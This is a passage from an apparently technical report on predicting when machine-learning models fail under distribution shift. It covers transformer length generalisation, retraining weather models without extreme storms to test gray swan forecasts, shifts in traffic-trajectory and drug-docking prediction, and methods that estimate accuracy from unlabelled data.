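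Other predictors did worse. The standard theory of what transformers can compute places them within the class TC0, roughly the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their components can count. Every task in the experiment belongs to TC0, so this theory would have predicted that transformers succeed on all of them. Traditional measures of a regular language's complexity also predicted the results poorly. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, did well on nearly all 17 languages, so the failures come from the transformer architecture and not from the general difficulty of the tasks.

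Seventeen languages is a small sample, and classifying each one required a hand-written program or proof. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, replaced this work with a procedure for deciding whether any regular language is in C-RASP. It starts from a finite table, the language's syntactic monoid, which records how strings combine to change the state of the machine that recognises the language. It then tries to rebuild the table from integer counters, adding counters whose values stay within fixed limits. The language is in C-RASP if and only if the procedure can reproduce the whole table this way. The running time is polynomial in the size of the table.

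The most striking example is a pair of languages that look almost the same. Strings in (ab+bbaa)* consist of any number of blocks, each either ab or bbaa, and strings in (ab+aabb)* are built the same way from ab and aabb. When trained on strings of up to 50 letters and tested on strings of up to 150, the transformer generalises on (ab+bbaa)* but fails on (ab+aabb)*.

The difference arises because counting can recover the position within a block in (ab+bbaa)* but not in (ab+aabb)*. Let the lead be the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. In (ab+aabb)*, the lead is 1 both after the opening "a" of a block and after "aab". Either letter can follow "a", but only b can follow "aab", so the network must know whether the lead was last at 0 or at 2, which is the problem of the latest reading again. In (ab+bbaa)*, the lead is −1 both after "b" and after "bba", but counting can distinguish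 them. A complete bbaa block passes through −1 twice and −2 once, and an ab block reaches neither. The number of visits to −1 minus twice the number of visits to −2 is therefore 1 after "b" and 0 after "bba", however many blocks came before. The same method fails for (ab+aabb)* because ab blocks also pass through a lead of 1, and correcting for the finished blocks gives the same value after "a" and after "aab".

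A person reading (ab+aabb)* would tell the two cases apart by the last letter, which is a in the first and b in the second. Yang and colleagues deliberately blocked this shortcut. Their models had no position encodings, and a separator after each letter marked where the model had to output the machine's state. They argue that a system that really tracks a state should still do so when irrelevant symbols come between the letters. The result for this pair may therefore not hold for a model that can look at the previous letter directly, and no decision procedure yet exists for models with position encodings.

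In tests on 125 languages, transformers trained on inputs up to length 50 and tested up to length 500 kept nearly perfect accuracy well beyond the training range on languages in C-RASP. On the other languages, accuracy usually collapsed soon after that range. The pattern held with ten times as much training data, and on a further set of 50 more complicated languages with training up to length 200. The boundaries of older language classes didn't match where transformers succeeded and failed. Li and Cotterell had suggested in 2025 that transformers fail outside a narrower class, the R-trivial languages, but they had tested only three languages in the gap between that class and C-RASP, which includes simple languages such as (ab)*, the repetitions of ab.

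Both groups of researchers gave the transformers a good chance to succeed. Huang and colleagues searched for training settings until a model did well on lengths up to 100. For each language, Yang and colleagues chose the settings with the best accuracy on the longest strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five models that fitted the training range perfectly. Failure after such a search is strong evidence that the task is beyond ordinary training, but success is weaker support for a forecast about a particular model trained once, because it shows only that some settings work.

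### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes a learner trained on every input up to a given length that fits all of them exactly and finds one of the simplest solutions. Real training uses a sample of inputs and adjusts the weights step by step, which doesn't guarantee one of the simplest solutions. The theorem also covers only transformers with absolute position encodings or none. This restriction may matter less than it seems, since the results of later experiments with rotary encodings were consistent with the criterion.

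A more serious gap for forecasters is that the theorem gives no value for N0, the context length beyond which success is certain. Training cannot rule out a wrong algorithm until it includes an input on which that algorithm fails, and that input may be very long. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 2026 proof that no algorithm can compute an upper limit on the required length for C-RASP as a whole. Forecasters can therefore use the criterion to identify length as the factor that will cause failure, but not to predict the length at which failure begins. For tasks outside C-RASP, the best available estimate comes from experiments, in which failure begins soon after the length of the longest training example.

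Bounded parity shows that a transformer can do poorly on longer inputs even when the task has a C-RASP program. The task is to accept a string if its number of a's is even and at most 2k. The cap makes the list of acceptable counts (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 2k) finite, so a C-RASP program exists. Zetzsche and colleagues trained the same small transformer on this task and on two counting tasks, then tested it on strings two to three times as long as the longest in training. Half of the strings were acceptable, so guessing would score 50%. On bounded parity, accuracy was nearly perfect for k = 2 but fell to 84.2% for k = 8 and 74.2% for k = 64. On the task of checking whether a string has more than k a's, accuracy never fell below 93.8%.

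They attribute the difference to the size of the program. Checking for more than k a's takes one comparison, and k can be written in about log k digits. Bounded parity needs a list that grows in proportion to k, and they proved that no much shorter program exists in the two fragments of C-RASP they studied. They also proved that the number of training examples required is at most exponential in the size of the program. That upper bound is exponential in k for bounded parity but only polynomial in k for the counting task.

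The explanation is plausible but incomplete. An upper limit on the examples required doesn't show that the task needs that many. From k = 16 upwards, the models also stopped reaching 100% on strings of the training length, so part of the loss came from failing to learn the task even at that length, which the theorem excludes by assumption. Still, program size is a useful second thing to check, because every real system has a maximum input length, and below that maximum even ordinary parity is a bounded task with a very long list.

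### What carried over to large pretrained models

All of these experiments used small networks trained from scratch on one task. Large language models have far more layers and are trained on enormous amounts of text, which might have taught them to overcome these limits. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested this with copying and retrieval. In the retrieval tasks, the model had to find a given symbol in a string and return its neighbour. If the symbol occurred several times, the instructions specified whether to use its first or last occurrence. C-RASP programs exist for copying strings without repeats and for retrieval at the first occurrence, but not for copying strings with repeats or for retrieval at the last occurrence. Returning the symbol to the left should be as easy as returning the one to the right.

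They first prompted four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on strings of up to 50 symbols. They then further trained GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on each task using strings of up to 100 symbols, and tested it on strings of 101 to 200 symbols.

| Task | C-RASP program? | Prompted models, up to 50 symbols | GPT-2 after further training, 101–200 symbols |
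|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a string without repeats | Yes | Fairly good | Perfect |
| Copy a string with repeats | No | Nearly perfect | Accuracy fell |
| Return the symbol after the first occurrence | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Return the symbol after the last occurrence | No | Poor | Accuracy fell |

The criterion failed to predict how the prompted models would do. They copied repeated symbols almost perfectly but did badly on a retrieval task that should have been learnable. They were also consistently better at looking right than left, and at copying forwards than backwards. Veitsman and colleagues traced this asymmetry to attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what followed it. Ordinary text gives a model much more practice at this than at the reverse. Disabling these heads made forward copying much worse but hardly changed backward copying.

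After further training on each task, GPT-2 matched the criterion on all of them, and the asymmetry largely disappeared. This is good evidence that pretraining hadn't removed the underlying limit. However, it comes from one fairly small model, and the researchers reported only the runs that fitted the training data.

They also looked for the limit in a more natural setting by asking the large models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens in scrambled mock Latin. The models could not have memorised this text or used its meaning to predict the next word. Errors almost always began just after an ambiguous token, meaning one that is followed by different tokens at different places in the paragraph. This is exactly where one would expect errors, given that no C-RASP program exists for copying with repeats. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, probably because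 the meaning of the text resolves the ambiguity. A test of where a model might corrupt a long list of identifiers or a DNA sequence should therefore use meaningless material with many repeated fragments.

For most pretrained models, outsiders also don't know the distribution of lengths in the training data. A user therefore can't tell whether a 50,000-token document is longer than those the model was trained on, or at what length the shift begins.

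### How written reasoning changes the prediction

A model that writes out intermediate steps before answering can store results in its own text and read them back. Earlier proofs showed that a transformer can in principle carry out any computation this way. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* whether a transformer can learn to do this in a way that generalises to longer problems. They proved that if the model writes with a fixed, finite set of symbols, any task whose reasoning steps have a C-RASP program still lies within TC0. Written reasoning therefore extends the guarantee of length generalisation much less than it extends what a transformer could compute.

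Parity does become learnable, because it lies within TC0 and only needs the right format. The model alternates between E ("even") and O ("odd") until it has written one more symbol than there are 1s in the input. For the input 1101, it writes E, O, E, O, and the last symbol correctly gives the number of 1s as odd. Each step requires only the previous symbol and a comparison of two counts, both of which C-RASP allows. Transformers trained with this format on inputs of up to length 30 generalised well to length 60, while models trained on more conventional steps failed.

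Two techniques extend the guarantee further. The first is to put a signpost, a unique marker, beside each item so that the model can find the item without arithmetic on positions. The markers that Zhou and colleagues put beside digits served the same purpose. The second is to record changes instead of values. If the log in the bin example contains only actual changes, the model can work out the bin's state by counting, without finding the latest reading. The bin is in its starting state if it has opened as often as it has shut, and in the other state if the counts differ by one. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with both techniques and a supply of signposts that grows with the problem, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, at every length. This proof also relies on idealised training.

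In experiments with ordinary training, signposts improved generalisation on evaluating logical formulas. On a task of tracking five objects through swaps and rearrangements, the model with signposts generalised to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved generalisation further. Prompts with signposts also generally helped three open language models on the same two tasks, without further training.

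A forecast should therefore account for the format of the reasoning as well as the task and the input length. Adding steps doesn't always help. Transformers already generalised to longer inputs when finding the most frequent symbol, but their performance on those inputs got worse when Zhou and colleagues added written steps, because the steps had no short RASP-L program. Longer reasoning also gives small errors more opportunities to compound, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Outside puzzles and short programs, it is often unclear which changes a model should record, and Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that designing such a format for a real-world problem can be difficult.

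## Withholding part of the domain from training to see what fails

Researchers can't create a hurricane stronger than any on record the way they can write a longer string. To find out how a weather model would handle one, they can remove the strongest recorded storms from its training data, retrain it, and test it on storms of that strength. The same procedure works for traffic and robot arms. The tests on longer inputs were a simple case of it, in which long strings were withheld from training.

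### How the test works

Suppose the developer of the sorting arm had recordings made at every light level from 200 to 1,000 lux. The developer removes those below 400 lux, trains a new policy from scratch on the rest, and tests it at the bench in dim light. The developer then runs the same test on a second policy, trained on all the recordings. If both do badly, dim scenes are simply hard. If only the first does badly, the cause is either the missing range or the smaller amount of data. To separate these causes, the developer trains a third policy on as many recordings as the first, but removes bright recordings at random instead of the dim ones.

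An ordinary test set can't show this kind of failure because developers usually choose it at random from their data. It has the same mix of conditions as the training set, so it also lacks any condition missing from training. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, trained five models to predict where road users will go next. With a random split, the error in the predicted final position was on average 0.6% higher on test scenes than on validation scenes. When they withheld unusual scenes from the same dataset for testing, the error was 11% to 21% higher.

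### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment of this kind in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input. It is trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

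Stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so Sun and colleagues removed every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms in Categories 3 to 5 on the five-category scale. They also prepared four other training sets and trained five copies of the network on each, starting from different random weights. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

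| Training set | Samples removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter, none with strong tropical storms | About the same as with the full set |
| No strong storms | All with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Growth stalled near 980 hPa, or the storm weakened |
| None in the Western Pacific | Those with such pressure in that ocean | Storms there grew, some to well below 970 hPa |
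| None in the North Atlantic | Those with such pressure in that ocean | Storms there grew, some to well below 970 hPa |

The networks trained without strong storms followed a storm's strengthening for about a day, but the predicted strengthening slowed sharply when the real pressure approached 988 hPa. If the forecast began after the pressure had fallen below that level, they predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full and random-removal sets reached Category 5, while every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa for five days. These networks did as well as the others on global weather, on weaker storms and even on the paths of the strongest storms, so the usual scores did not reveal the failure.

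The training data still included low pressure, which is common in the storms outside the tropics that were kept. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Keeping strong tropical cyclones from another ocean in the training data helped much more, though the forecasts were still usually worse than with the full set. To judge whether an event is out-of-distribution, a forecaster should therefore look for events anywhere in the training data that work the same way, rather than only checking the range of one variable.

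This is strong evidence about FourCastNet, because the full and random-removal networks were tested on the same storms and passed. The test is also severe, since it required extrapolating from Category 2 to Category 5, and a real gray swan might exceed the record by much less. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share the limitation because they learn in much the same way, but they didn't test any. They chose FourCastNet partly because it takes relatively little compute to train, but each copy still took about a week on four graphics processors.

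### Rain in Dubai

A later case shows how a model can forecast a local record without being able to forecast events stronger than any in its training data. In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 mm of rain in 12 hours on the area around Dubai, nearly twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a regional gray swan because the training data contained similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. A global gray swan would be stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data.

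To test whether those distant storms mattered, they trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours and left Dubai's data unchanged. The rain forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressure pattern correctly.

The result shows that GraphCast applies what it learns in one region to another. It is weaker evidence that the model needed the distant storms to exceed the local record, because the altered data contained storms with too little rain for their winds and moisture, which taught the model something false. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without the distant storms would be a cleaner test, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

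GraphCast also underpredicted rainfall within its training range. For the five heaviest comparable rainstorms of 2020 to 2023, all above 90 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 mm, although its training data included a storm of 126 mm. This is partly because such networks tend to smooth out small-scale detail. So a forecast that is too low doesn't by itself show that a model can't extrapolate.

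### Waiting for records to fall

Researchers can test a model without retraining it by using events that broke records after its training period. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a point on land exceeded its 1979–2017 record for that month. They found about 163,000 heat records alone. On average over all weather, most of the AI models beat HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. On the record-breaking events, however, HRES beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have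 a structural problem with extrapolation.

Two later papers dispute that conclusion. The AI models in the comparison are trained to give a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, which is too low whenever the outcome is extreme. Suppose a perfect forecaster expects 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C. On the days that exceed 40°C, the temperature averages about 41.1°C, so the forecast is 3.1 degrees too low. On the days that exceed 42°C, it is about 4.7 degrees too low. The error therefore grows with the margin even for a perfect forecaster.

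Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also compared the models on records that both had forecast, where HRES still did better. But when Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a coarser grid in *Beyond the record*, the ranking for temperature could reverse depending on whether they took ERA5 or the European Centre's own analysis as the truth. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference, so that part of the original finding is better supported.

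Both papers then tested newer AI models that produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts that gives each outcome a probability. They compared these models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2's probability forecasts of records three days ahead also scored 24% better. The ranking was less consistent against ERA5, but the AI models again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

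Van Velthoven and colleagues found that AI forecasts were better than physics-based ones for heat and cold when the threshold was set at the old record, with mixed results for wind. For heat, the AI advantage grew as they raised the threshold further above the record. Much of that growth came from fewer false alarms, however, and only 28 observed cases remained at the highest threshold. On those cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones.

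These results overturn the general claim that physics-based forecasts are better on record-breaking heat. They don't contradict the cyclone experiment, because a temperature that breaks a record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and so be in the training data of a model trained on the whole world. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and suggest retraining without extreme events for further evidence.

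AI forecasts of tropical cyclones have also improved. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, report that the AI model FGN predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, but still underestimated peak winds. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, largely addressed that weakness by adding a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training data. The resulting model, WeatherNext Cyclones, gained a day or more of lead time over leading operational models for both path and intensity forecasts. Its success suggests that some of the earlier weakness came from global data that understate a cyclone's strongest winds. It doesn't show how well the model would predict a storm stronger than any in the database.

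### Similarity to the training data in drug design

Biologists use a graded version of the test for models that predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, fits into a protein. In 2025, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues introduced Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 protein–molecule structures published after the models' training cutoff. For each structure, they measured how closely the binding site and the molecule's position resembled the nearest example in the training data, then compared accuracy at different levels of similarity. The four models they tested, including AlphaFold 3, became less accurate as similarity fell, and they concluded that the models largely memorise binding positions.

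A curve like this is more useful to a forecaster than a single score, because a chemist can measure how similar a new target is to the training data before trusting the prediction. But nobody retrained the models, so the unfamiliar structures may also be harder for other reasons. Separating the two explanations would require a model trained on close relatives of those structures.

### Unusual traffic

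Navarro and colleagues worked with about 45,000 traffic scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. They ran three tests, each withholding scenes from training based on a different feature. The first withholds the 15% of scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores, such as those in which several road users are about to cross the car's path. The second withholds scenes with unusual road layouts, mostly long, straight roads. The third withholds the 15% of scenes with the most road users who don't affect the car's decisions, and then erases those road users from the test scenes. Because the third test changes two things at once, its result is harder to interpret.

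The type of error depended on the factor. On the safety-relevant scenes, the average error in final position rose by 11%, and predicted paths came too close to another road user 26% more often. On the scenes with erased road users, position error rose by 21%, but these near-collisions became rarer. Someone who looked at only one measure would have misjudged one of the shifts.

The benchmark scores both quality and stability because a poor model can look robust when it has little accuracy to lose. When unusual road layouts were withheld, a naive model with no map and no information about other traffic missed the final position by 8.0 metres on familiar scenes and 7.7 on withheld ones. Wayformer's error rose from 2.7 to 2.9 metres, so it would rank below the naive model on stability alone, despite being much more accurate on both sets of scenes.

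Quality is the naive model's error divided by the tested model's error. Stability is the tested model's error under a random split divided by its error under the controlled split. For each error measure, the benchmark takes the geometric mean of the ratios on familiar and withheld scenes, then averages the results across measures. The rankings by quality and stability were nearly opposite. Wayformer had the highest quality. AutoBot, the smallest of the four serious models, had the lowest stability, even though its predictions led to the fewest near-collisions.

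The stability score has two weaknesses. First, its reference is the error on randomly chosen scenes, so a drop in stability may partly reflect harder scenes. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing all their networks on the same storms. Second, Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so chance differences between training runs may be affecting the scores. On the road-layout test, the naive model's position errors were about a quarter lower than under the random split, on both familiar and withheld scenes, and dividing the same scenes differently shouldn't make all of them easier.

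### When the data cannot determine the rest

For some systems, it can be proved mathematically that models cannot generalise to a withheld region. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, studied models that learn a system's law of motion from recordings of its behaviour. Many systems can settle into more than one long-run pattern, depending on their starting state. A nerve cell, for example, may rest or fire repeatedly. The starting states that lead to a given pattern form its basin of attraction.

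Mathematical proofs show that general-purpose deep learning generally can't recover a basin of attraction that is missing from the training data without suitable assumptions about the form of the law governing the system. They also show that the resulting error, measured over all starting states, is proportional to the volume of the missed basin.

Suppose, for example, that a quantity x changes at the rate x − x³. It settles at 1 from any positive start and at −1 from any negative start. A model that uses x − x³ when x is positive and x − x³/9 when x is negative reproduces every recording with a positive start perfectly, and its two halves join smoothly at zero, but from a negative start it settles at −3. More recordings with positive starts would never reveal the mistake. But if the modeller knows that the law is a cubic polynomial, four exact measurements of the rate at different positive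 values of x determine it everywhere.

The extra knowledge has to be correct. The result doesn't apply to systems with a single long-run pattern, where one long recording can be enough. It matters most for machines or natural systems that a disturbance can push into a different regime, such as an ecosystem close to collapse. No number of recordings from the normal regime alone can support a forecast of the other one.

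### When these tests mislead

The withheld factor may not be the one that changes in use. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicts cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but does worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Withholding strong storms from training would not have revealed this, since FourCastNet predicted paths equally well whether or not it had trained on them. Similarly, a robot policy that copes with dim light after training in bright light may still fail when someone moves the camera. Each retraining tests only the factor, or combination of factors, that the experimenter thought to withhold.

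The retrained model also differs from the one in service. The factory arm learned from recordings down to 200 lux, while the experiment withheld recordings below 400 lux from the retrained model. A failure just below 400 lux suggests that this kind of policy will also fail just below 200, but only if dimming the light has a similar effect at both levels. At 150 lux, camera noise might cause trouble that never appeared at 350. Models trained on the same data can also behave differently outside it, so it is worth training several copies, as in the cyclone experiment, which used five.

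Further training of the deployed model takes less compute than full retraining and keeps more of the original system, but that model has already learned from the cases the experimenter wants to withhold. Traces of them may remain, so the model may appear to extrapolate when it is partly relying on those traces. Full retraining can also leak information about the withheld cases. FourCastNet's training compares its predictions with the next two weather states, so Sun and colleagues also had to remove the two samples before each strong storm to avoid training the network to predict it.

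## Estimating lost accuracy from unlabelled data

Withholding data from training tests a model on conditions that its developers already have on record. Often, though, developers have plenty of data from a new setting but no correct answers for it. Suppose the sorting arm moves to a second factory, where its camera takes 10,000 photographs in the first week. An inspector would need days to sort those parts by hand. Researchers have found ways to estimate a model's accuracy from such photographs without the correct answers. Under many shifts the estimates are within a few percentage points of the true accuracy, but under others even one of the better methods is wrong by nearly 20 points.

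### Accuracy on a line

These methods build on a pattern in how classifiers lose accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar test images against its accuracy on shifted ones, such as satellite pictures from later years. On many datasets the points lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 98.4% of the variation among 162 models that classified satellite images, and 99.6% among 219 models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Training a model for longer, or on more of the familiar data, only moved it along the line.

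The line is straightest after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b.

Suppose the slope a is 0.8 and the intercept b is −0.5. For a model with 95% familiar accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, and 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.5 is 0.816. Φ(0.816) is about 0.79, so the model's predicted accuracy in the new setting is about 79%. A model with 99% familiar accuracy would get about 91%, so a four-point difference in the familiar setting corresponds to a twelve-point difference in the new one.

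Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the relationship is linear. It treats two classes as round clouds of points with a flat boundary between them. A classifier's accuracy then depends only on the distance from the boundary to the centres of the clouds, measured in units of their spread, and the probit transform recovers that distance from the accuracy. If a shift multiplies the separation of the centres by α and the spread by γ, every classifier's distance changes by the same factor, α/γ, which is the slope of the line. The theory assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifiers. It also predicts an intercept of about zero, whereas real lines often have one of −0.2 or −0.3, so it explains why the line is straight better than it explains how much accuracy is lost.

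### Agreement in place of accuracy

Fitting this line requires correct answers from the new setting. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a substitute that needs no labels: how often two networks give the same answer for an image, right or wrong. Where the accuracies of neural networks lie close to a line, their rates of agreement do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept.

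1. Train several networks on the same labelled data, with different designs or random seeds. Copies saved at different stages of one training run also work, though slightly less well.
2. Measure each network's accuracy on familiar labelled images that it did not train on.
3. For every pair of networks, measure how often the two agree on familiar images and how often they agree on the new ones.
4. Apply the probit transform to these rates and fit a line through the pairs.
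5. Check the fit. If the pairs scatter widely, the accuracies probably don't lie on a line either.
6. Put each network's familiar accuracy into the equation of the line.

Suppose one pair of networks for the arm agrees on 92% of photographs from the old factory and 73% from the new one, and another pair agrees on 97% and 84%. The line through these two points has a slope of about 0.8 and an intercept of about −0.5. A network that was 95% accurate at the old factory should therefore be about 79% accurate at the new one. A real fit would use many more pairs.

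A refined version of the method also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new images. Its average error was between 0.3 and 2.1 points on seven of the eight datasets where the line fitted well. On the eighth, CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of a standard set of small photographs, it was 3.9 points. Agreement there lay almost perfectly on a line, but that line differed slightly from the one for accuracy. For a network with 95% accuracy on familiar images, the agreement line predicts 88% on the new ones, while the true accuracy line gives 84%. A tight fit in step 5 is therefore good evidence that accuracy also follows a line, but weaker evidence that it follows the same line.

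Baek and colleagues could not explain why agreement tracks accuracy so closely, and it does so only for neural networks. Random forests and other older methods also have accuracies that fall on a line, but their agreement follows a different line.

The method also needs networks that make different mistakes, which is a problem for developers who briefly adapt a large pretrained model to their task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of producing varied copies of one pretrained model. Shuffling the training examples, or giving each copy a different subset of them, left the copies agreeing too often on shifted data, so the predicted accuracy would be too high. Starting each copy's final layer from different random weights was the only method that reliably made the two lines match. On artificially corrupted photographs, the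 average error was 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers and 37% with shuffling.

### What a model's confidence can tell

Training several networks takes a lot of computation, and a forecaster may have only one. A classifier normally assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the highest probability is its confidence. Several methods estimate accuracy from confidence, each under a different assumption.

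The simplest method uses the model's average confidence on the new images as the estimate of its accuracy. This assumes that the model is calibrated on those images, so that it gets 80% of them right when its confidence is 80%. Networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar data, which makes the estimate too high. Another method, difference of confidences, starts with the model's measured accuracy on familiar images and subtracts the drop in average confidence from those images to the new ones. This corrects for overconfidence if the model is equally overconfident on both sets.

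*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. The predicted accuracy on new images is the share of them above the same threshold. For this prediction to be correct, the number of new images above the threshold must match the number the model gets right, though they needn't be the same images.

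The choice of method can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose the arm's network has 95% accuracy and 97% average confidence at the old factory, and 90% average confidence at the new one. Average confidence predicts 90% accuracy at the new factory, and difference of confidences predicts 88%. If 95% of the old photographs but only 80% of the new ones have a confidence above 0.7, thresholded confidence predicts 80%.

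In tests by Garg and colleagues, accuracy estimates from thresholded confidence were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points for newly collected ImageNet photographs and 2.7 for satellite images. Estimates from average confidence were off by 6.0 and 12.8. Both methods did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of object, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. Errors then ranged from 7 to 18 points for thresholded confidence and from 22 to 30 for average confidence. For the arm, the equivalent would be a type of defect that never appeared in the recordings.

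### Ten methods on 29 datasets

Researchers had mostly tried these methods on artificial corruptions, such as added noise or blur. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they compared each method's ranking of the models with the ranking by true accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7.

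By that standard, the agreement line was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, thresholded confidence on 19, COTT on 18, and neighbourhood invariance on 15. COTT measures how far a model's predicted answers on the new data are from the mix of correct answers in the familiar data. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model's answer stays the same when a tester slightly alters the image. The table shows results for these four methods on six of the datasets.

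| Dataset | What changes | Agreement line | Thresholded confidence | COTT | Neighbourhood invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| FMoW | Year and region of satellite images | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied tissue images | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.51 |
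| CelebA | Hair colour and sex of people pictured | 0.16 | 0.39 | −0.83 | 0.03 |

The size of the visible change is a poor guide to which datasets are difficult. Backgrounds vary widely in NICO++, but nearly every method works there, probably because the link between objects and labels stays the same. The worst results came from three datasets with a strong spurious correlation, meaning a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but doesn't determine it. In CelebA's training photographs, blond people are mostly women, so networks confidently classify blond men as not blond. COTT even reverses the ranking of models there. The test group consists mostly of blond men, so a perfect model would answer "blond" almost every time, and COTT would underestimate its accuracy because the mix of answers differs from the one in training.

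Rank correlation helps people choose between models, but it doesn't show how far an estimate is from the truth. A method that overstated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a rank correlation of 1. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, report errors in percentage points, averaged over 18 test settings. COTT was wrong by 6.7 points, thresholded confidence by about 8.5, average confidence by 12.3 and difference of confidences by 12.7. They did not test the agreement line. Their own method, which also uses answers from a general-purpose image model, was wrong by 6.5 points. When they replaced those answers with random ones, the error rose only to 8.1, so most of the method's accuracy doesn't come from the general-purpose model.

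These errors are larger than those in the papers that introduced the methods. On CIFAR-10-C, thresholded confidence was wrong by 3.9 points in Garg and colleagues' tests and by 14.2 in Li and colleagues' later tests. Li and colleagues included networks saved at different stages of training, and Baek and colleagues had already found that thresholded confidence does badly on weak models. A forecaster with a well-trained network can probably expect an error smaller than 14 points, though 3.9 may be optimistic for a new kind of shift. Nearly all this evidence comes from classifiers. The arm is classifying when it chooses a bin but not when it grasps a part, and these methods don't directly estimate how often it will drop one.

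### When the line breaks or reverses

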